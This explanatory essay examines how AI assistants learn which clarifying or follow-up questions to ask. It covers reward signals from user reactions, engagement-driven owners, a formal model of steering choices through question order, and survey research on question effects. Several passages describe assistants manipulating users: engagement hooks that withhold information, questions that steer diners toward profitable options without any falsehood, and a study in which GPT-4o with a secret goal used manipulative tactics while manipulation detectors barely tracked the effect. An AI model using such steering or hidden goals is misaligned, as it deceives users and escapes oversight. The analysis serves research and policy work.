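# Assistants that learn which questions to ask: manipulation, disclosure, consent and opt-out

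## Why is it an ethical question which questions an assistant asks?

An AI assistant is a computer program that people can ask, in ordinary language, to do things such as compare products or book a table. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as a system that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with what the user expects. To do that, the assistant has to find out what the user expects, and often the quickest way is to ask.

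A woman asks an assistant for a restaurant for tonight. Before recommending one, it asks whether she wants meat or fish, whether she prefers somewhere elegant or informal, and how much she would like to spend. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives this example and writes that the user may come away feeling that the assistant chose the restaurant for her through its questions. Real products are already close to this. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT has searched for free tables through booking services such as OpenTable, using details like cuisine, budget and atmosphere.

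These are innocent questions that a good waiter might ask. They raise an ethical issue because an assistant can learn from its users' behaviour which questions to ask, how many and in what order, and because someone decides what that learning is for.

### What a question does to a choice

Most obviously, a question obtains information. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks because it needs the answer for the user's task. Such questions work. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites earlier research in which a single well-chosen clarifying question improved search results, but adds that systems still seldom ask. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary assistant with one that asks people about their situation before giving health advice. Users of the asking assistant far more often replied with a relevant detail, such as that they enjoyed walking or that a rash was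 painfully itchy.

The information an assistant asks for may not benefit the person who gives it. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) deals with customer-service chatbots that are meant both to answer the customer and to find out something the business wants to know. When the chatbot decides to probe, it is instructed to answer the customer's message, add a transition sentence, and then ask the business's question. A restaurant assistant that asks "Are you celebrating something?" may be trying to find the customer a quiet corner table. If the customer says yes, the owner also learns that they are probably willing to spend more than usual.

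A question also frames the choice. Asking "Elegant or informal?" makes the evening a decision about style, which the woman might not have been thinking about. Once she has said "informal", she is likely to judge the suggestions by how informal they are. Another assistant could have asked first about distance, noise or steps at the entrance.

Her answer also removes options from view. Suppose the town has forty restaurants, twelve of them elegant. "Informal" leaves twenty-eight, her budget cuts those to fifteen, and "fish" leaves four, of which the assistant names one. One of the twelve elegant places was a fish restaurant with a cheap early-evening menu, and she would have liked it best of all. She ruled it out without considering it, because she rejected the whole category on a general impression of what was in it. If the assistant had asked about price instead of style, the restaurant would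 have stayed on the list. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) builds a formal model on this feature of questions, in which each question divides the remaining options into groups and the user picks the group that looks best on average.

Finally, a question prolongs the conversation, which can be good. In the health comparison, users of the ordinary assistant were more likely to change the subject or end the conversation before it could learn about their situation. But every extra turn takes the user's time and patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) lets real users decide when to stop in its tests, and measures the burden on them as well as how well the result fits what they wanted.

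A follow-up prompt is a question or offer that an assistant adds after a complete answer and that invites another turn. Shape of AI's *Follow up*, a guide for people who design assistants, lists "Do you want results for Europe only?" as a clarifying question and has a separate entry for "conversation extenders", which suggest something more to do once an action is complete. It is often impossible to tell which kind a question is from its wording alone. "Would you prefer somewhere quieter?" is a clarifying question if the assistant has not yet found a suitable restaurant, and a follow-up prompt if it has.

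Follow-up prompts can be useful, since a person who has just booked a table may well want directions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in assistants, applies the term "engagement hook" to any tactic that extends the conversation beyond what the user asked for, including holding back information that the assistant could have given at once. *Asking Forever* (2026) describes how an assistant can keep a user talking with questions that all bear on the request, which makes such withholding hard to spot from inside a conversation.

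Companies adjust these habits. In March 2026 OpenAI changed one of its models to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it introduced a new default model that OpenAI says "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". Each change altered the conversations of very many people who had no part in the decision.

### How one user's reaction reaches the next user

An assistant's policy is the rule by which it decides what to say or ask next. Most of that rule is in the numerical settings of a language model, which training adjusts, and not in a list that someone wrote. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) uses "clarification policy" for one narrow part of the rule, the decision whether to ask a clarifying question or answer straight away. A full policy also covers which question comes first and when to stop asking.

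The optimisation goal, or objective, is the quantity that a developer trains an assistant to increase. For a restaurant assistant, it might be the share of diners who liked their meal, the average rating of a conversation, or the number of users who return within a week. The choice matters even among goals that all sound helpful. Su and Healey found that a model quickly learned when to ask, but its final answers stayed much less accurate, even when it had chosen correctly between asking and answering. A developer who measured only the asking would have wrongly concluded that training was nearly complete.

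A goal such as "diners who liked their meal" is too distant to guide training response by response, so the developer also needs a reward signal, a number given to a response during training that makes similar responses more or less likely in future. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using its reward signals, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

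Suppose a restaurant assistant asks a woman whether she wants somewhere elegant or informal. She answers, accepts the recommendation and taps a thumbs-up. The system stores her messages, answers and rating, as well as how long she used the assistant and whether she comes back. Such records are called interaction data. At the next round of training, the developer turns some of this data into a reward signal. If conversations that begin with the question about style tend to earn a thumbs-up, the policy becomes more likely to begin with that question. A man who looks for a restaurant the following month uses the assistant with the changed policy, and his reaction is recorded and can influence what later users are asked. He cannot see that other users' ratings helped determine which question the assistant asked him first.

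Meta has run a loop like this on a real product. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a response, and they do so for about one response in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million recorded examples to train a separate model to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart. They used its prediction as a reward signal for the chatbot, alongside two others for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares how they behave. Each version handled at least a million user messages. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, or roughly 128 per 100,000 responses instead of 100.

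Rewarding the assistant for hearts also changed how many questions it asked. Both versions trained with this reward ended their responses with about half as many questions like "How can I help you further?", although none of the three reward signals was specifically about questions. Users tend to give a heart as a friendly way of closing a conversation, so the training favoured responses that close conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said "bye" when the user wasn't leaving. Han and colleagues mention other reactions that a developer could reward instead, including whether the user continues the conversation and whether she returns the next day. If Meta had rewarded continued conversation, the number of follow-up questions would probably have gone up.

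Their reasons for choosing hearts also show how one goal can serve another. Hearts were plentiful enough, easy to interpret and correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation does not establish that hearts make people return. Still, a user who knew only that the chatbot was "trained on hearts" would have missed part of why the company cared about hearts.

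Users' reactions can change how often an assistant asks questions even if those reactions are never used in training. Before a release, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between responses and their patterns of use. If a version that asks more questions does better and the company releases it for that reason, all users get more questions.

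### One question, three owners

Suppose three companies each own a copy of the restaurant assistant. The first wants a good match, so it rewards the assistant when diners later report that they enjoyed the meal. The second takes money from restaurants and rewards bookings at the ones that pay. The third sells advertising around the conversation and rewards longer conversations. On a warm evening, all three assistants ask the same woman, "Would you like to sit outside?"

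If the company wants a good match, the question survives training because people care about terraces and about half of the remaining restaurants have one. If the company takes restaurants' money, the question may survive because the paying restaurants happen to have terraces, so a "yes" leaves mostly those on the list. If the company rewards time, it may survive because people who get this question go on to look at photographs, ask about outdoor heaters and stay four minutes longer. The woman sees the same sensible question in each case and can't tell from it whose assistant she is using. No one at the companies needs to have thought about terraces, because the reward signal is enough to select the question.

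OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which the company optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Another of its advertising principles is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The blogger Reece (2026) quotes this principle but worries that a company earning money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* calls the principle a notable departure from most platforms that depend on advertising. However, a promise about answers does not cover the questions ChatGPT asks. ChatGPT selects advertisements partly by the topic of the conversation, which a question can change.

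Advertisers can now pay for the questions that are suggested to users. In 2024 the search company Perplexity began showing sponsored follow-up questions. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow up questions* gives the example "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?", where Indeed is a job site and one of the advertisers. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) notes that the policies of most popular search engines rule out commercial interest as a reason for suggesting one query over another, but it also names a Google product that lets website publishers take revenue into account. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reported that OpenAI was testing ads that open a conversation with a business-sponsored agent when clicked. In that format, at least, the click and the label give the user some idea of whose interests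 are involved.

An owner's goal can also differ from the user's for good reasons. Banchio and colleagues mention safety, fairness and exposure to a balanced range of sources, and a city might reasonably want its restaurant assistant to send some diners to new restaurants. The user can also reject every suggestion. So steering, which means influencing the option a person ends up with, is not wrong in itself, and philosophers disagree about what turns it into manipulation. But Gabriel and colleagues point out that the features that make an assistant helpful, such as fluent conversation and close attention to the individual, also make people vulnerable to inappropriate influence.

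Since the woman cannot work out the goal from the questions, three practical issues follow. The first is what the owner should tell her about the goal, and when. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for a ChatGPT update, and it did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The second is what she agrees to when she starts using the assistant, since its policy may be different next month. The third is what she can refuse. ChatGPT's free users can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, but a diner might instead object to the storage of her answers, the use of her reactions in training, or questions already shaped by other people's reactions.

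## How does an assistant learn which questions to ask?

An assistant has to guess what the user wants if it never asks, but asking about everything takes up the time the user hoped to save. It therefore has to learn how much an answer would help and weigh that against the user's effort in giving it. A small mathematical model makes this comparison precise and shows how badly users can fare when a developer rewards the wrong quantity.

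### What an answer is worth

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, describe a user who has n preferences about a task, each a choice between two options. The assistant asks about k of them, guesses the rest and gets B of its guesses wrong. The user's utility, a number for how well the exchange went for her, is

U = n − k − B.

The assistant loses one point for each question it asks and one for each wrong guess. If an answer revealed only one preference, asking would never raise its score, because the question would lose at least as many points as the mistake it prevented. Asking can raise the score because preferences are related. A diner who wants candles on the table probably also wants a long wine list, so her answer about candles improves the assistant's guess about wine.

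In the model, users belong to one of two types with opposite tastes, and each preference has a fixed chance of departing from the type. Suppose a dinner involves ten such preferences, and the chance of departure is 10%. Half of the diners want a special evening, and half want a quick, cheap meal. An assistant that asks nothing gets half its guesses wrong, so expected utility is 10 − 0 − 5 = 5.00.

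After one question, the assistant identifies the diner's type correctly nine times in ten. Each of its nine remaining guesses is wrong if it has the right type but the preference departs from that type (0.9 × 0.1), or if it has the wrong type and the preference follows the diner's true type (0.1 × 0.9). Each guess therefore has a 0.18 chance of being wrong, which gives 1.62 wrong guesses on average, and expected utility rises to 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38.

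| Questions asked (k) | Expected wrong guesses (B) | Expected utility (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 6.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 4.47 |

The second question hardly helps. If its answer agrees with the first, the assistant keeps its guess about the diner's type. If the answers conflict, the two together give no information about that type. A third answer can break the tie, but asking two extra questions loses two points and prevents only 0.76 wrong guesses, so the assistant should ask once and then recommend.

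Now suppose the developer rewards the assistant for every turn of conversation and sets a limit of five questions. The assistant asks all five, because each one adds a turn. The diner ends up with a utility of 4.47, less than the 5.00 she would have had from an assistant that guessed blindly. The developer might not notice, because the more accurate recommendations and longer conversations both look like success. With no limit, the assistant would ask about all ten preferences, get every one right and leave her with a utility of zero.

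The best number of questions also depends on who the other users are. Suppose that nine diners in ten want the special evening. The highest average, 8.20, then comes from asking nothing and treating everyone as the majority type. Diners in the majority get 9.00, but the rest get 1.00 because the assistant is wrong about nine of their ten preferences. If it asks one question and follows the answer, both groups can expect 7.38. This lowers the average, so a developer who maximises the average will leave the question out, and diners with unusual tastes will get 1.00 instead of 7.38.

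Park and colleagues examined this conflict using real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and subtracted 0.3 points per question instead of one. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility but favoured people with common tastes. When the researchers gave more weight to the people who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

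More concern for the worst-off users does not always mean asking more questions, because those users have to answer them too. In the two-type model, which assigns a higher burden to each question, the best number of questions falls back to zero when concern for the worst-off is extreme. The model also assumes that the assistant knows how common each taste is and that every user finds a question equally tiresome, though someone typing with one hand on a crowded bus would find it more so.

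### Rewarding a question in training

A developer cannot measure U from a real conversation, because nobody counts the wrong guesses. Recent training methods therefore simulate users whose wishes are known. A second language model receives a description of what the user wants and answers the assistant's questions accordingly. The assistant practises on many such conversations and receives rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning. The methods differ mainly in what they reward.

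One approach scores each question by how much its answer helps. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, call their version CIGAsk and train it on tasks with a known correct answer, including questions about company accounts. One such question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model told to clarify asked for "more context", got the same question reworded, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

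To score a question, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the language model, which training no longer changes. It measures how probable the correct answer is according to this copy, first with the user's reply in the conversation and then without it:

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reply only restates the original question, the gain is close to zero, so a vague request for context gains almost nothing. Freezing the copy keeps the standard from shifting as the assistant learns. When Li and colleagues let it shift, the trained model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when they kept it fixed.

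Information gain can only score questions that the model asks, so it can't be used to train the model when to stay silent. A second reward therefore gives the model 0.3 points for asking when a request is ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request straight away or asking about a clear one. Without this second reward, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without information gain, it still asked about 76% of them but used the replies less well.

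On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer, the model trained with the full method scored 0.795, against 0.312 for an untrained model that always answered directly. However, the trained model also asked questions in response to about 26% of the requests that were already clear. Only about 16% of the requests in the accounts dataset are ambiguous, so in a hundred requests the model would ask about 14 useful questions and 22 unnecessary ones.

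The formula measures information about whatever target the developer chooses. If a restaurant owner replaced the correct answer with the amount a customer is likely to spend, the same formula would favour questions that help the owner.

Many requests have no single correct answer to measure against. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) work on assistants that may search the web for half an hour before delivering a report, so a misunderstanding at the start can waste much of that time. They took 50 research tasks, removed details to make each request vague, and kept those details as a list of hidden wishes. They added wishes drawn from the criteria for grading the reports, then used both sets to generate 371 practice conversations.

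Training has two parts. On the recorded practice conversations, a question scores well if it asks one thing at a time and is close in meaning to a hidden wish that would make sense to ask about at that point. The researchers then add conversations with a simulated user, in which the assistant loses points for repeating itself or wandering off the subject. The assistant earns 3 points for the best possible question, loses 3 for the first repeated question and loses 7 for the second.

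A version trained without these penalties scored just as well in tests on recorded conversations, but in live exchanges with the simulated user, only 13% of its questions matched a hidden wish, compared with 36% for the full version. The best rival method reached 21%, and the clarification step built into OpenAI's research tool reached 11%. When Luo and colleagues put their assistant in front of OpenAI's tool, the overall score of the finished reports rose from 36.6 to 44.9.

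Asking more questions helped up to a point. The assistant uncovered 14% of hidden wishes in three turns and 27% in nine, though a smaller fraction of its questions succeeded. At twelve turns it found hardly anything new and the reports got worse. The developers set the number of turns in each conversation, so the assistant did not learn to stop at nine.

Real users stop answering questions when they lose patience, so *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* compares assistants trained with patient simulated users to assistants trained with impatient ones. The researchers take a detailed description of a photograph, hide between one and fifteen details, and reward the assistant for the share it recovers by asking questions. The patient user answers every question, while the impatient one stops answering at a point the assistant cannot predict, which should teach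 the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

With a patient user, training raised the share of details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could not ask questions, the trained and untrained versions recovered about the same amount, so the improvement came from asking better questions. Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage. With an impatient user, the version trained that way recovered 65.9% of the details, and the other trained version recovered 69.1%.

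The researchers then tested the patient-trained assistant in a preregistered study of 76 people. Each participant looked at a picture, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked so that the assistant could have the picture recreated. With the trained version, people answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished about a minute and a half sooner, and got a closer match. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, participants' answers were longer too, and a whole exchange came to 267 words instead of 195. The k in Park and colleagues' formula counts questions regardless of their length, so a lower k does not guarantee less work.

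None of these methods, in their main experiments, subtracts a fixed amount for every question as U does. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that comes closer. An assistant gets one point for working out what a simulated user meant, and loses points for the length of its own messages and for bad moves such as asking again once the meaning is clear. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the right meaning in about 79% of conversations, but GPT-4.1 needed 1.2 turns on average and scored 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout needed 2.1 and scored 0.44. In a shopping version of the test, another model lost so many points for its questions that its total fell below zero.

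All the simulated users in this research have fixed wishes before the first question, and the 76 participants also had the picture in front of them throughout. An assistant trained this way cannot gain anything by changing what a user wants, which is a safeguard. But the tests also cannot show whether its questions would change what people want outside the laboratory, where a diner may have no view about elegance until an assistant brings it up.

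### Products judged by how long people stay

A company with real customers has records of how they behave, but no list of their hidden wishes. Meta trained its chatbot directly on such records, in the form of heart reactions. Other companies use behavior records to judge a design they produced in another way.

Jarboui and Memari (2025), in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, describe a shopping assistant from Gorgias, whose system handles about 200,000 shopper messages a day for thousands of online shops. The engineers wrote its rule for asking questions themselves. For each request, the system finds the 50 best-matching products and converts their relevance scores into shares that add up to one. It then calculates how evenly the shares are spread:

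broadness = −Σ P log P / log 50,

where P is each product's share. The result runs from 0, when one product has the whole share, to 1, when all 50 are equal. With only four products, and log 4 in place of log 50, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give 0.12. Below a certain threshold the assistant recommends something, and above it the assistant asks a question. The word "nails" therefore leads to a question in a shop that sells hundreds of nail products, and to a recommendation in a general beauty shop that sells a few.

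Each shop can choose a preset called "educational", "balanced" or "pushy", which moves the threshold, so the number of questions a shopper gets depends partly on the shop's choice.

The developers wanted to increase engagement, which they defined as the average number of rounds in a session. They ran an A/B test on real customers without asking them, and the new rule led to longer conversations than the old one. Purchases rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. The test is good evidence that the rule caused the extra length, but much weaker evidence that shoppers benefited. Extra rounds mostly reduce U, and the study does not report how often people found the right product.

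Jarboui and Memari take the longer conversations as a sign that the assistant was collecting context for a better recommendation instead of pushing products. They may be right, but their own analysis of a million opening messages suggests that most shoppers arrive with a product in mind, and a question about their general interests could simply delay them. Gorgias can't tell from the number of rounds whether the questions helped or delayed shoppers. It would have to ask them whether they found what they wanted, or check how many later returned their purchases.

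Another common measure is how often users return. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba assistant that answers questions about players, results and transfers. It launched in June 2026, and its developers spent the summer improving it and compared use in July and October. The share of users who came back exactly a week after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October as in July, and the average user asked 1.36 times as many questions. The share of conversations with at least three turns was 1.5 times as high.

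The developers had aimed for correct, fuller and faster answers and had not trained the assistant to bring people back. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the score for factual correctness rose from 75.8 to 86.3 and the average wait fell from 26 seconds to 16. Better answers may have brought people back, but nobody assigned users at random to the old and new versions, and July and October fall in different parts of the sporting calendar. Fans have more reason to return when there are matches to follow. Chen and colleagues say that the upgrade alone cannot account for the differences. They also report ratios without the underlying numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the weekly return rate went from 2% to 5% or from 20% to 48%.

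In an early round of interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations*, eight out of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One said it was more like talking to a doctor. In the next round, the assistant placed its questions inside or after long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Another thought they were "rhetorical questions to consider". An assistant therefore has to make clear that its questions need answers, as well as choose them well.

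In the main comparison, 130 people each discussed a health question of their own with both the asking assistant and an ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the asking assistant as more helpful and better tailored to them, and its questions as more relevant. Conversations with it were longer, at 4.5 turns against 3.7, and the extra length came from people who wanted to know what was causing a symptom. One would expect questions to help most in these conversations, since patients often don't know which details matter.

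The asking assistant also had a different screen layout, with answers in a separate column, which may explain part of its advantage. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Still, unlike the shopping test, the study provides evidence that people can find a longer conversation more useful.

Participants showed no clear preference between the two assistants when asked which they would choose for a future topic. A company that judged the assistants only by this measure would have had little reason to keep the one participants found more helpful.

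## How far can questions steer a person's decision?

In theory, an assistant can steer someone to a worse restaurant with a well-chosen question, without saying anything false. In experiments with people, the order and wording of questions usually make a small difference and occasionally a very large one. Assistants with a secret goal have changed what people in experiments believed and did with their money, but those assistants made arguments as well as asking questions.

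### Steering in theory

In Banchio and colleagues' model, the user picks whichever group of options looks best on average, and the assistant keeps splitting that group until one option remains. The assistant knows what each option is worth to its owner but not to the user, and at the start the user doesn't know what each option is worth to her either.

Suppose a town has three restaurants, and a woman would rate an evening at the bistro 5, at the grill 1 and at the trattoria 6. If the assistant asks "The bistro, or something else?", she compares 5 with 3.5, the average of the other two, and chooses the bistro. If it asks "The trattoria, or something else?", she compares 6 with 3 and chooses the trattoria, which she would enjoy most. The assistant tells her nothing false in either conversation. She passes over the trattoria in the first one only because the question groups it with the grill.

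No series of questions can lead her to the grill. The three restaurants have an average value of 4, and however the assistant splits a group, at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's. She always picks the part with the highest average, so the average of her remaining options never falls, and she cannot end up with a restaurant worth less than 4. But if the assistant knows her tastes, it can get her to accept any restaurant worth at least 4 with a single question that asks her to choose between it and all the others.

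The floor can be very low. Suppose the town has ten restaurants, and she would rate one 10, another 2 and the other eight 0. The average is 1.2. If the assistant asks her to compare the restaurant worth 2 with the rest, she weighs it against their average of about 1.1, accepts it, and misses the one worth 10. Steering can therefore harm her most when there is one excellent option among many poor ones, which is also when good advice would help her most.

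A user may never notice that questions are steering her decision. Banchio and colleagues prove that the user in their model never regrets an earlier answer, because each new question offers her something at least as good as the groups she turned down seemed when she rejected them.

In the model, however, the assistant does not know her tastes, which limits what it can do for its owner. Suppose the bistro and the grill each pay the company $10 for a booking, while the trattoria pays 10 cents. A man who also uses the assistant would rate the bistro 1, the grill 5 and the trattoria 6.

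| Opening question | The woman (bistro 5, grill 1, trattoria 6) | The man (bistro 1, grill 5, trattoria 6) |
|---|---|---|
| "The bistro, or something else?" | Bistro | Trattoria |
| "The grill, or something else?" | Trattoria | Grill |
| "The trattoria, or something else?" | Trattoria | Trattoria |
| "Bistro, grill or trattoria?" | Trattoria | Trattoria |

If the assistant always opens with the same question, at least one user goes to the trattoria, whichever question it is. The company then earns 10 cents from that user when another question would have earned it $10. The less the trattoria pays, the smaller the share of its possible earnings the company gets. A fixed order therefore has no useful worst-case guarantee, since for every order there is some user from whom the company earns almost nothing of what it could have. In his article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares such an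 assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, and he thinks the result complicates calls for full transparency.

The company does better if the assistant chooses at random between opening with the bistro and opening with the grill, with equal chances. The company then earns an average of $5.05 from each of them, the woman and the man, which is just over half of the most it could have earned. With n options, the best random policy always secures more than 1/(n−1) of that maximum. In the worst case, the user's favourite is the option that pays the company least, and only one other option can beat it, provided the assistant opens with that one. There are n−1 candidates, so a random guess has a probability of at least 1/(n−1) of being right. When some options pay more than others, the assistant should open with those more often.

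This guarantee protects the company's income and does nothing for the diner. It also shrinks quickly, from 50% with three restaurants to about 2.6% with forty. But it applies to an assistant that knows nothing about its users. One trained on interaction data might use a diner's earlier bookings to predict whether she would accept the bistro, and would then rely less on a coin flip.

The best policy in the basic model is to propose one option at a time and ask whether the user wants that or something else. It never includes questions about style or price, because category questions group good options with bad ones, which weakens the company's worst-case guarantee.

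### What the model leaves out

The woman in the example takes the bistro because she judges "something else" by its average. If she looked ahead, she would realise that she could turn down the bistro and then refuse the grill, so "something else" was worth 6 to her. If she had eaten at the trattoria before, she could ask for it. Real diners often know something about what they like, and they can ask their own questions.

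Users can also leave. Suppose the woman would rather cook than accept anything that looks worth less than 5.5. The options in "The bistro, or something else?" look worth only 5 and 3.5 to her, so she closes the app and the company earns nothing. If the app had listed all three restaurants, she would have stayed and chosen the trattoria. When Banchio and colleagues allow users to leave, the best policy sometimes shows such a list, and every option has some chance of appearing, so being able to leave protects even the users who stay.

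Hiding options has the opposite effect. In the basic model, every restaurant belongs to one of the groups. But if the assistant can leave restaurants out, and the user doesn't know about them or go elsewhere, its best policy is to show her only the most profitable one. It could then send the woman to the grill after all. An assistant that names one restaurant out of forty may be closer to this case than to the basic model.

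Banchio and colleagues call their paper a theoretical exercise, and they ran no tests on people. How much of this steering would work on real people depends on how strongly questions influence their answers, which survey researchers have studied since the 1940s.

### How questions change answers

In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% when interviewers had just asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. Many people apparently felt they had to grant the other side a right they had claimed for their own.

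Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated two other classic experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries. In one, participants were asked whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. In a German sample, 78% said yes when this question came first, but only 57% did when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a serious birth defect. The difference was between 8 and 15 points in most samples, and there was no clear effect in Japan. One explanation is contrast, since a reason can seem weaker to people who have just considered a stronger one. Similarly, an assistant might make a $60 dinner seem cheaper by first asking about a $200 tasting menu.

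Question order had little effect on answers about the birth defect, perhaps because most people found that reason compelling whatever came before it. The other experiment asked whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns. Changing the order of the two questions shifted answers by at most about six points.

Researchers remember experiments like the one from 1948 because the effects were so large. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) give a better idea of what is typical by pooling 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each experiment, half the people heard two possible answers in one order and half heard them in reverse. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last. Only about a fifth of the experiments had an effect too large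 to put down to chance. The shift was bigger when the question was hard to follow or the answers were whole sentences.

These people were listening on the telephone, so the figure may not carry over to text that a user can reread. Even a two-point shift matters more in an assistant than in a poll, because the assistant uses the answer to remove restaurants. If the same shift held for "Elegant or informal?", about 22,000 more people in a million conversations would answer "informal" when that word came last, and the elegant restaurants would be removed from their lists.

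### How questions change behaviour

In one experiment, researchers asked students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% of them reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who had not been asked. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. One proposed explanation is that the question brings a person's existing attitude to mind, making her more likely to act on it. Another is that she imagines the behaviour and later finds it easier to do.

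Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests involving about 55,000 people. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. If 50 people in a hundred would do something anyway, an effect of that size raises the number to roughly 61. Small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished, and when Wood and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect fell to 0.15.

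Later studies of health behaviour found smaller effects. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an effect of 0.06. Six of these trials showed no effect, and in those six the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. In one of the six, researchers sent questions about bowel cancer screening to almost 20,000 people in Scotland and compared them with a similar number who received only a letter. Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, found an effect in between.

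| Review | Evidence | Effect (standard deviations) | People in 100 who act, if 50 would anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 21 tests on consumer choices | 0.34 | 65 |
| Wood and colleagues | All 116 tests | 0.24 | 61 |
| Wood and colleagues | All tests, adjusted for unpublished studies | 0.15 | 57 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 96 studies | 0.14 | 56 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 health trials | 0.06 | 53 |
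| Miles and colleagues | 6 preregistered health trials | −0.02 | 49 |

A newer review, *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It found that patients who filled in a questionnaire were 17% more likely to show the outcome under study, such as getting a vaccination, but this estimate comes from only seven articles.

In some ways, an assistant's questions resemble those in the studies that found larger effects. Wood and colleagues found that asking had more effect on things that are easy to do, and that the effect faded with time. Attending a screening appointment takes effort, and the trial in Scotland followed people for six months, whereas someone who answers "Would you like wine with that?" can order it with one tap a few seconds later. But the effect was smaller in the field than in laboratories (0.17 compared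 with 0.38), and smaller among other people than among students (0.12 compared with 0.31). The figure for consumer choices, 0.34, also has no separate adjustment for unpublished studies, so it is probably too high for an ordinary customer.

The effect was no larger in studies that asked more questions about the behaviour. In studies that included questions about how much people would regret not acting, the effect was only 0.08, possibly because people noticed the pressure and resisted it. Asking people to predict what they would do seemed to work better than asking what they intended, but few studies used intention questions alone, and the difference could be due to chance.

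All these figures are averages over questions that researchers wrote in advance, and the results varied widely between studies. A developer who trains an assistant on users' reactions is in effect searching for the questions that influence people most. Those questions might have quite a large effect even if the average question has none.

### Whole conversations with a hidden goal

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

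Four of the assistant's six versions had a secret goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other two had no secret goal. The secret goal was harmful in two versions and beneficial in two, and one version of each kind also used the participant's personal profile.

Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose assistant had no secret goal, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are more informative, and were about twice as high among people whose assistant had a harmful goal. People gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

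Shen and colleagues also ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the transcripts. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's ratings moved. The best of them, a general score for persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o a transcript and had it estimate the change directly, the correlation was 0.46.

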